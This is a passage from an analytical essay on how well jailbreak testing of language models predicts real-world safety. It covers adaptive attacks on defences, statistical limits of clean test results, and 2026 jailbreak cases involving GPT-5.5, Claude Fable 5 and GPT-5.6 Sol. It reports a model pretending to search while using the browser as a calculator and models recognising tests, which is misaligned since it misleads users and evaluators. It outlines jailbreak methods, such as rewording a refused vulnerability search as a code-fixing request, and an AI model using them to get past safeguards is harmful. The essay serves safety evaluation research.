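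The score gives every attack equal weight, so it understates the danger from the most effective ones. Two of the attacks lowered safety a great deal, and one had almost no effect. If one attack in a list of twenty always worked and the others never did, the model would give safe answers 95% of the time, but an attacker who knew the right attack would succeed every time. Goel and colleagues say that their score is not an assessment of risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

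The automatic grader is a more serious problem. On a sample of 921 items that the researchers had rewritten with the attacks, it marked 17.1% of harmful answers as safe and 29.7% of safe answers as harmful. The researchers had preferred a grader that errs towards marking answers as harmful. If those error rates held throughout the attack phase, the true share of harmful answers would be about 19%, not the measured 40%. The error rates must have been different for plain prompts, where the grader marked only about 20% of all answers as harmful. Some of the apparent fall in safety under attack could therefore be a rise in false alarms. The researchers consider the grader steady enough for broad grades but not accurate enough for a finished benchmark.

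Tests that use only single messages can also miss jailbreaks that work in longer conversations. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares the two kinds of attack on 15 models. In conversation, the attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by almost 35 percentage points against Amazon's Nova Lite. Because the change varies so much between models, a developer could not estimate the success rate in conversation by adding a standard margin to the single-message score. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, though its inclusion of the Nova Lite result suggests it was not looking only for alarming numbers.

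### Attacks that adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve recent defences, adapting their attacks to each one. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The automated attacks worked in a loop. A program proposed inputs, scored how close each came to the goal, and used the scores to produce better ones. In one version, a language model wrote the attacks, and the researchers updated its parameters whenever it did well. In another, a language model modified the most promising attacks so far. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 people.

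| How the defence works | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds protective instructions to the prompt | 3 | 95% or more |
| Trains the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters text with a separate model | 4 | Over 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Checks for tampering with information hidden from the attacker | 2 | 95% for one; the attacks got past the other in every case |

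Only two of the twelve defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten were meant to stop prompt injection by untrusted text, so the evidence on jailbreaks is thinner than one might expect from twelve defences. One of the two jailbreak defences added instructions to the prompt, and attacks on it succeeded 96% or 98% of the time, depending on the method. The other, Circuit Breakers, trained the model on attacks, and attacks on it always succeeded.

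The gap between fixed tests and adaptive search was largest for a defence called MetaSecAlign. Attackers succeeded 2% of the time with a standard set of prompt injections, a figure a developer could have published in good faith, but 96% of the time with the adaptive search.

One of the hidden checks gives a rare measure of how much it helps an attacker to know how a defence works. The search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of the defence, and 95% once the researchers supplied a full one. Keeping the design secret had stopped only a minority of attacks.

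People still did better than programs. On a selected group of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the competitors together succeeded in all of them. There were hundreds of competitors, which gave them many chances, so this doesn't mean that a typical participant outperformed the program. But a developer who had relied on the program would have approved some defences that people could break. Nasr and colleagues also found that automatic graders could be fooled, and checked their successful attacks by hand.

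They gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, so their experiments mostly don't show how much effort an attack takes. They argue that a defence should not count as truly secure if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. By that standard, a defence that an expert can break in 7 hours also fails. The UK AI Security Institute puts more value on delay, arguing that strong safeguards on the most capable models can give society time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. The need for several hours of expert work may well be enough to stop an attacker with little skill or patience, but only while the expert's result stays private. Once it is public, the next person may need only 10 minutes to look it up.

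## What a clean test result can and cannot show

A test that finds no jailbreaks is still informative, because a model that failed often would probably have failed at least once. How informative it is depends on how many attempts the testers made and how closely those attempts resemble what people will try after release. Testers can use simple mathematics to account for the number of attempts, but not for how realistic they were.

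### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer to a fraction p of requests, and testers send it n independent requests. Each request has a chance of 1 − p of causing no failure, so the chance of a completely clean test is (1 − p)^n. The usual question is how large p could be before a clean test became a fluke with a chance under 5%. The borderline case is:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so:

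p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons use it when they read of a complication rate of zero.

Suppose a test of 100,000 requests finds no failures, and the product receives a billion requests a day. The upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000, so the result is compatible with up to 30,000 failures a day. Most tests are much smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions a day. With only 1,000 test requests, the limit in the example rises to three million failures a day. Lowering it to one a day would take three billion test requests without a failure, equal to three days of the product's entire traffic.

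The limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits out of caution can cause errors in further calculations. A developer might test 100,000 requests for each of twenty kinds of harm, find no failures, and add up the limits to get 600,000 failures a day. But if all twenty rates were at their limits, it would be almost impossible for all twenty tests to come back clean.

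### Why attackers break the assumptions

The rule assumes that trials are independent, testers recognise every failure, and test requests come from the same mix as real ones.

A test can contain many prompts but few independent trials. If a program rewords 100 ideas 1,000 times each, and success depends only on the idea, the 100,000 prompts count as 100 trials. When none succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is then about 3%, not 0.003%. Real tests probably fall between these extremes, because rewording sometimes matters a great deal, as the past-tense attack showed.

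Medical trials can also miss failures, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If an automatic grader misses a share m of harmful answers at random, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers rises from 3/n to 3/(n × (1 − m)). The grader in the MLCommons draft benchmark missed 17.1%, which would raise the limit only to about 3.6/n. But if a grader always misses one kind of harmful answer, a clean test sets no limit on how often that kind occurs.

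The assumption about the mix of requests is the biggest problem. The failure rate p is an average over whatever people send, and an attacker can send only what works. A test drawn from ordinary traffic in 2023 might have contained hardly any Zulu. An attacker who knew that GPT-4 often answered harmful requests in Zulu could have written every request in that language and succeeded about half the time, however low p was.

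Attackers also adapt, and if they publish a prompt that works, thousands of other people may use it. Failures after release can therefore come in bursts that can't be predicted from a failure rate measured the week before.

### Hours of search

For red-teaming, hours of work are a better measure of effort than the number of prompts. Suppose a flaw exists that testers find at an average rate of λ per hour of work by one tester. By the same reasoning as before, with hours in place of requests, the chance that they miss it in T hours is:

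P(missed) = e^(−λT)

As an illustration, assume testers find a particular flaw on average once per 10,000 hours of work. In 3,000 hours, they have a 74% chance (e^(−0.3)) of missing it. To reduce that to 5%, they would need 30,000 hours, about fifteen people working full-time for a year.

After release, the same flaw faces many more people. The wait for its discovery depends on how many of them are looking.

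| Search after release | Mean wait | Range covering 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tester-hours a week | 10 weeks | 4 days to 30 weeks |
| 10,000 tester-hours a week | 1 week | 9 hours to 3 weeks |
| 100,000 tester-hours a week | 17 hours | 52 minutes to 50 hours |

The flaw is equally hard to find in every row, and the testing before release was equally good. A popular product could be jailbroken on its first day and an obscure one only after months because of the difference in attention alone. The ranges in the last column are wide because luck also matters a lot. Even at a constant 1,000 hours a week, one of two equally hard-to-find flaws might take four days to find and the other 30 weeks. How long a single flaw took to find after release is therefore poor evidence of how well the developer tested its model.

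A model may also have many flaws. If it has ten, each with the same λ of one in 10,000, testers have a 95% chance of finding at least one in 3,000 hours, but on average they find fewer than three. Even if they repair those perfectly, about seven of the ten remain at launch. At 1,000 hours of public use a week, the mean wait for the next discovery is then about ten days, compared with ten weeks for a single flaw.

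Testing finds flaws more slowly as it goes on, because some are much easier to find than others. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives test data from a military-style command and control system whose faults were corrected as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and correcting them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini add that a correction can introduce a new fault of any severity.

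### Clean hours when the rate is unknown

Testers do not know λ, and a clean result has to serve as evidence about it. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what someone with no prior opinion about the rate should conclude after t₀ hours without a failure. The chance of getting through another t hours without one is:

P(no failure in t more hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after 3,000 clean hours there is an even chance that another 3,000 hours of the same kind of search will find a jailbreak. Users who together spend 100,000 hours a week searching would do that much in about five hours.

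By this formula, the results of Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration are unsurprising. After 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak in the bounty, the chance of finding one in the demonstration's 3,700 hours would have been 44% if the two trials had been alike.

Prior knowledge can improve on these odds, but it has to be strong. Littlewood and Strigini studied aircraft software, for which the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, longer than anyone can test. They calculate that someone who wants even odds of a million hours without a failure, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in those odds before testing. A developer could cite a model's training or the record of similar models as grounds for such confidence, but the history of jailbreaks gives little support for it.

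### Kinds of input that nobody tries

A single rate λ hides how testers divide their time. It helps to split it in two:

λ = s × r

Here s is the share of testing time spent on the relevant kind of input, and r is the rate at which testers find the flaw while trying that kind. If nobody tries it, s and λ are both zero, and the chance of missing the flaw is 100%, whether testing lasts 3,000 hours or three million.

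Many of the flaws published in 2023 and 2024 seem to have had a high r and an s close to zero. If an hour of trying a neglected language is enough, on average, to find the flaw, a team that spent 1% of its 3,000 hours on that language would be practically certain to find it. Those 30 hours would have done more to find the flaw than the other 2,970, so a total of hours means little unless the developer also describes what the testers tried.

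The public is more varied than the testers, as well as more numerous. People around the world write in different languages and have different habits and hobbies, so most kinds of input will eventually be tried by somebody. A flaw whose λ was zero before release can therefore have a substantial λ the day after.

### Forecasts from near misses

A yes-or-no test loses information because a language model's answers to the same prompt vary from one attempt to the next. A prompt that gets a refusal in one test might still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. A developer with access to the model can often calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer without waiting for the model to give it.

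Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and the more prompts people send, the worse the worst one is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that this growth is fairly regular:

−log P(n) ≈ C × n^(−β)

P(n) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest probability to expect among n prompts. C and β are constants estimated from the test. Anil and colleagues found a similar formula for very long prompts, but in theirs n is the number of examples within a single prompt.

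Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, gives a reason to expect such a pattern. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. They transform the ten highest probabilities in a test so that the results should lie on a straight line, fit the line, and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

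A test that produces no harmful answers can still give evidence that they may appear when more prompts are tried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. A test that collects one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would probably find no harmful ones. But the formula predicts a chance of about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and one in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

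To test this method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. Overall, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, 86% were that close.

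The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the probabilities instead of the highest ten, underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% were typically wrong by a factor in the thousands. These errors are less alarming than they sound, because the predicted and true probabilities differed by less than two percentage points on average. The largest ratios presumably came from tiny probabilities.

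Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one exact harmful sentence. This understates the danger, because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers collected 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

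No experiment used more than a thousand times as many queries as the test, so nobody has checked whether the method can predict from a test of 1,000 queries what will happen in a product that handles billions. The queries for each substance all came from the same model and the same instruction, and none responded to a refusal. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt and say they did not study the effect. The method can predict how bad the worst prompt will be only for the kinds of prompt in the test. If the test contains no prompts in Zulu, for example, its ten highest probabilities give no information about how the model would respond to them.

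### Replaying users' conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its test requests more realistic by using messages from real users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a conversation that a user had with the previous model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. They use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

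OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, without account details. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts in advance, revised them after the launch, and only then looked at the real rates. Across several models, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically lead to a forecast of about 15 or 7.

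OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a smaller median error, 1.2 times, but this measures how faithful the simulation is and involves no forecast about a new model. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the results with what the model had actually done. By then, OpenAI had changed its system too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

The method is good at predicting the direction of large changes. It was right in 12 of the 13 cases where a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases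 per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

Realistic conversations also reduce the risk that a model will recognise a test and behave differently. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the examples from every conventional test, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A clean result on artificial prompts is weaker evidence if the model can tell them apart from real ones.

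A clean test result shows little about determined attackers, partly because what they do is rare. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million would miss it about 90% of the time, but a product with a billion conversations a day would produce 100 such failures daily.

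A bigger simulation would catch more of these, but it would still replay messages that people wrote to an older model. Someone attempting a jailbreak chooses each new message based on the last reply, so they would have written something different to the new model. The simulation generates only one reply, so it cannot follow a conversation that gradually turns harmful. It also cannot include techniques invented after launch. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts, API access and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, and a careful attacker could choose any of these.

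A rate per 100,000 replies also gives every reply equal weight, so a universal jailbreak that one person used successfully would hardly change it. OpenAI calls the method "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial testing, and its system card reports the jailbreak tests separately.

### What the rate of new finds reveals

Software testers have another way to learn from a search that found nothing. Many use fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, observed that someone who had run a fuzzer for a week without finding a vulnerability had no sound way to estimate the remaining risk. He proposed estimating it the way ecologists estimate how many species a survey has missed.

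An ecologist who keeps seeing species for the first time has clearly not seen them all. Alan Turing and I. J. Good turned this idea into a formula during their wartime work on the German Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts:

chance that the next observation is new ≈ number of species seen exactly once / number of observations

In software, the "species" can be the parts of a program that inputs reach. If 100,000 inputs have reached 50 parts exactly once each, the next input has about a 0.05% chance of reaching a new part. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) explains why this estimate is useful even when no bug has appeared. The next input is at most as likely to reveal a bug as it is to reach new code, so the estimate also gives a ceiling for the chance of revealing a bug.

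That argument doesn't apply to language models, because almost every prompt runs through the same code. A harmless question and a successful jailbreak differ in the numbers the model computes, and there is no agreed way to divide those numbers into parts and check which ones a test has reached.

Testers could apply the formula to attack methods instead. Suppose a team records 60 successful attacks, 25 of which used a method that no other attack used. The chance that the next success will involve a new method is then about 25 in 60, or 42%, and the team should keep testing. If every method had turned up several times, the chance would be close to zero. Publishing this figure alongside the hours spent testing would be useful, but it depends on how testers classify methods. One tester might count all role plays as a single method and another might count fifty. The figure also describes only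 what the same team would find next, and members of the public who think differently may find other methods.

### Where jailbreaks differ from ordinary software faults

Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must statistically represent real use, which they consider difficult but sometimes achievable. Tests of a chatbot under attack have no fixed pattern of use to represent, because use changes in response to the weaknesses people find. This problem does not arise for aircraft software, because pilots do not search for a combination of inputs that will crash the plane.

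Rare faults also matter more when people can share them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A company could reasonably leave such a fault alone, because it would stay rare. But a jailbreak that ordinary users would stumble on just as rarely stops being rare as soon as somebody publishes it, because others can then copy it.

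Faster computers have not solved the problem in either field. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed their argument and noted that very long simulated tests had become practical, which made doubts about the test equipment, and about whatever judges the results, more important. Automated red-teaming has the same problem because a program can easily produce a million attacks, but the developer still has to trust a grader to recognise the successful ones.

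Language models are easier to test than ordinary software in one respect. A model's chance of giving a harmful answer can rise gradually, as it did with Anil and colleagues' long prompts, and a developer can measure the rise while the model is still refusing. An engineer can similarly overload a bridge to learn how close it is to failing, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no comparable measure of stress, because it fails on particular combinations of events that are hard to foresee.

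## Jailbreaks before and after three launches in 2026

Between April and July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Testers had found universal jailbreaks in both OpenAI models before launch, and OpenAI made repairs before releasing the models. Testers had found none in Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew it three days after release because of a US government order.

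| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Reported search effort | Six hours of expert work for the successful attack | Thousands of hours in total | Over 700,000 hours of computing, plus five outside teams |
| Universal jailbreaks found before release | At least one, in cybersecurity | None | Some in every round of UK testing, in cybersecurity |
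| First news after release | No universal jailbreak in a July test of known techniques | Narrow bypass within two days | No universal jailbreak in the same July test |

Events after each launch are a poor measure of how strong the model's safeguards are, so the details of the tests matter more.

### GPT-5.5 and an unconfirmed repair

The UK AI Security Institute's six-hour attack on GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, according to OpenAI. It also worked on multi-step tasks that the model carries out by itself, which is how a serious attacker would want to use it. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the Institute could not confirm whether the final safeguards stopped its attack because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem.

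By launch, OpenAI's safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and the company had verified. This is good evidence that the safeguards stop those particular attacks but, as with the blocked suffixes of 2023, much weaker evidence that they stop new ones.

In biology, experts who persisted could get past the model's own refusals, but a classifier caught the most serious cases.

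### The bypass of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work, and describes it as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic designed Fable 5's safeguards to keep those abilities from the public, and doubled the staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch.

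The US government, the UK Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order. The company added that somebody would probably find one eventually.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

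Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, made the finding that mattered. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, and she described the method in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to look for security problems in open-source code with publicly known flaws and in new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code instead, and used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs.

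This was a jailbreak by the formal definition given earlier, since the model refused a plain request and then supplied much of the same information when the researchers reworded it. It would not have been one on many other models. Anthropic found that publicly available models could identify the same flaws without any bypass, presumably because their developers allow such requests.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, so the discovery came no more than two days after release. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take down both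 models but no details of the threat.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut off access for everyone.

Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, with a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, while CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%. The difference matters to someone who can keep trying, because up to one attempt in 100 gets through at the first rate and one in 1,000 at the second. Anthropic says any answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the classifier also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

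Because of the suspension, the public had had only three days to look for a universal jailbreak when Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had found one. By 7 October, 120 days after its release, Fable 5 had been in public use for about 101 days.

### Anthropic's case and the government's concern

Anthropic argued that the bypass had unlocked nothing dangerous. It tried the same material on less capable models, and several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws listed in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic therefore classed the bypass as minor, meaning it reached only into the classifiers' safety margin.

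The government did not include its evidence in the order. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally. According to Axios' sources, Amazon's report showed a way to reach parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose such a threat because they did not surpass Mythos's level. Any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could strengthen its own defences.

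Another source accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and thought the suspension would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. A press report that Willison quotes suggested that access might return once "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". A better classifier would address the worry about the model, but not necessarily the complaint about the company's conduct.

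Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders ask every day. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Moussouris thought the jailbreak was easy but that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Willison agreed that the ban was absurd, since coding models exist to fix bugs and security flaws are the most important bugs to fix.

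Moussouris had read the report, but she had received it from Anthropic. The opinion of the government's own testers may be stronger evidence, though this account of it also comes from Anthropic. The company says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

### Whether the bypass justified withdrawal

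Anthropic's main argument was about consistency. Every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so the company believed that treating one as grounds for a recall "would essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers. The official's remark about Mythos suggests the reply that this rule would apply only to the most capable models. But if the danger comes from abilities that only those models have, a bypass should matter only when it unlocks those abilities, and getting Fable 5 to do what Haiku 4.5 can do unlocks none of them.

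The Amazon researchers, however, had chosen code with known or planted flaws. The success of weaker models therefore shows that those flaws were easy to find, but not what Fable 5 would have found if someone had used the same rewording on well-defended software that only a Mythos-class model can break. A tester could measure this by giving Fable 5 the reworded request on such software and comparing its score with Mythos 5's. Anthropic's account of its review includes no such comparison, so its claim that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" describes only what happened in one report.

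The gap is probably small. The researchers needed several manual steps to turn the output into test scripts, which makes the method hard to use at scale. Anthropic says that in September it also began letting people use Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, to look for software vulnerabilities, though still not to develop exploits. The change allowed most of what the bypass had unlocked, though the one exploit demonstration would still have been prohibited. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the change, because customers had complained about false alarms.

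The bypass also gave officials very little evidence about whether a universal jailbreak existed. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks, as they do in every model. If a narrow jailbreak turns up within days whether or not a universal one exists, finding it should hardly change anyone's estimate of the chance that a universal one exists.

The government's better argument was that it had little time. On 12 June a large company had warned officials about a model they considered more dangerous than any other on the market, and the review that followed took more than two weeks. Officials could lift a suspension later, but they might not have been able to undo the effects of a serious attack. Anthropic was also judging its own product. A short pause would have been defensible on those grounds, even though the bypass turned out to be minor.

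But the order was badly suited to that purpose. It applied only to foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the technique. It also covered Mythos 5, which only trusted organisations could use. It took both models away from people who were using them to repair software.

A narrower remedy was probably available. Requests that Fable 5's classifiers block go to the weaker Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could perhaps have sent many more coding requests there while it built a more precise filter. On the evidence now public, the bypass needed a quick repair but did not justify nineteen days without the model. Officials could not have been sure of that on the first evening, and the two sides had no agreed scale for judging how severe a jailbreak was.

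### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI ran a much larger automated search for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 graphics processor. It then tested the best jailbreaks it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can require hundreds of actions. This is a stricter test than grading a single answer, because the attacker has to keep the model working until it completes the task.

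With the safeguards' blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its abilities. With blocking on, an attacker using the jailbreak solved 10% of the tasks in OpenAI's first round of testing and none after further repairs.

The zero result applies to only one attack. A developer that fixes whatever it finds with one search method will eventually find nothing more with it, even if other kinds of attack still work.

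Four private organisations also searched for jailbreaks for more than a month, starting on 3 June. While testing, they could see the classifiers' verdicts and read the reasoning of the model that decides what to block. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch.

The UK Institute had similar access and also knew the exact wording of the rules the safeguards enforced. The system card confirms that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model looked for vulnerabilities and developed exploits, and they seemed to leave its abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported attack, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

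OpenAI therefore released Sol knowing that skilled testers with this level of access would probably find another universal jailbreak. Its stated aim is to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding one, and it does not claim to have eliminated them.

OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than narrow ones for much the same reason as Sharma and colleagues, because a serious cyberattack needs dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitoring system caught 80.6% of the dangerous cyber material. If each harmful step had an independent 20% chance of getting through, an attacker who needed ten steps in a row would succeed about once in ten million attempts. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are not independent, because whatever got the first one through will probably work on the rest.

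By this reasoning, the Institute's findings were much more serious than Amazon's, although they led to no suspension. The Institute reported privately to OpenAI, which made repairs before launch, whereas Amazon went to the government after Fable 5 had launched. Officials also regarded Mythos as the more dangerous model.

People needed only hours to find a jailbreak, although programs had spent the equivalent of 80 years searching. The Institute could see the safeguards, which must have helped. Nasr and colleagues had also found in 2025 that human competitors could break defences that automated search could not. And OpenAI had already fixed what its programs found, so the model the testers faced had become resistant to attacks by programs in particular.

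The Institute also tested Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak. Fable 5 may well have been harder to break, but the comparison is uncertain because Anthropic does not say in its statement how many hours the Institute spent or how much of the safeguards its testers could see.

The two companies also restrict different kinds of security work. Fable 5 blocked even requests to find vulnerabilities, while OpenAI allows much of this work but tries to stop large-scale automated searches and the building of complex exploits. Blocking almost a whole subject is easier than separating forbidden security work from permitted work that looks much the same.

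### FAR.AI's test of known techniques

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested Fable 5, Sol and two competitors in the week of 13 July. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks into 67 components, such as fictional framings, invented conversation histories, encodings and fixed follow-up questions. They drew most of these from published research, code repositories and online communities. Because developers often block the exact wording of widely shared prompts, the researchers wrote new versions of the techniques.

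The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways. For each model, the researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts put together. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
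|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The figure for the last two models is a statistical lower limit, because the search never succeeded. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's post about the test, reports that a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 that covered only cybersecurity cost $24 to find.

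Against the weaker models, expert attacks were much more likely than random ones to be universal jailbreaks. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% were, compared with 1.8%. The experts seem to have exploited the same weaknesses as the random attacks, but they used the most effective components more often. Both kinds of attack did best in the same domains. The experts had not tailored their attacks to any one model, so Timm and colleagues think a determined attacker could find even more jailbreaks.

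The results for Grok also show that a developer can make a model more resistant to jailbreaks in one domain but not in others. Expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

None of the 1,000 random attacks worked on Fable 5 or Sol, which by the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate for each model at 0.3%. If the sample was fair, up to 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could still be universal jailbreaks of either model, though the true number may be zero. The expert attacks make a large number less likely, because the experts' choices had worked about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini, but none worked on Fable 5 or Sol.

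FAR.AI argues more broadly that an attacker refused by one model can go to another. That makes the government's treatment of Fable 5 harder to defend. A month after the order, anyone with the right tools could have found a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for less than the price of a restaurant meal for two. The official who spoke to Axios might reply that Grok lacked Mythos's hacking ability. But a standard based on hacking ability does not address chemical, nuclear and explosive threats, and FAR.AI's attacks on Grok worked for those too.

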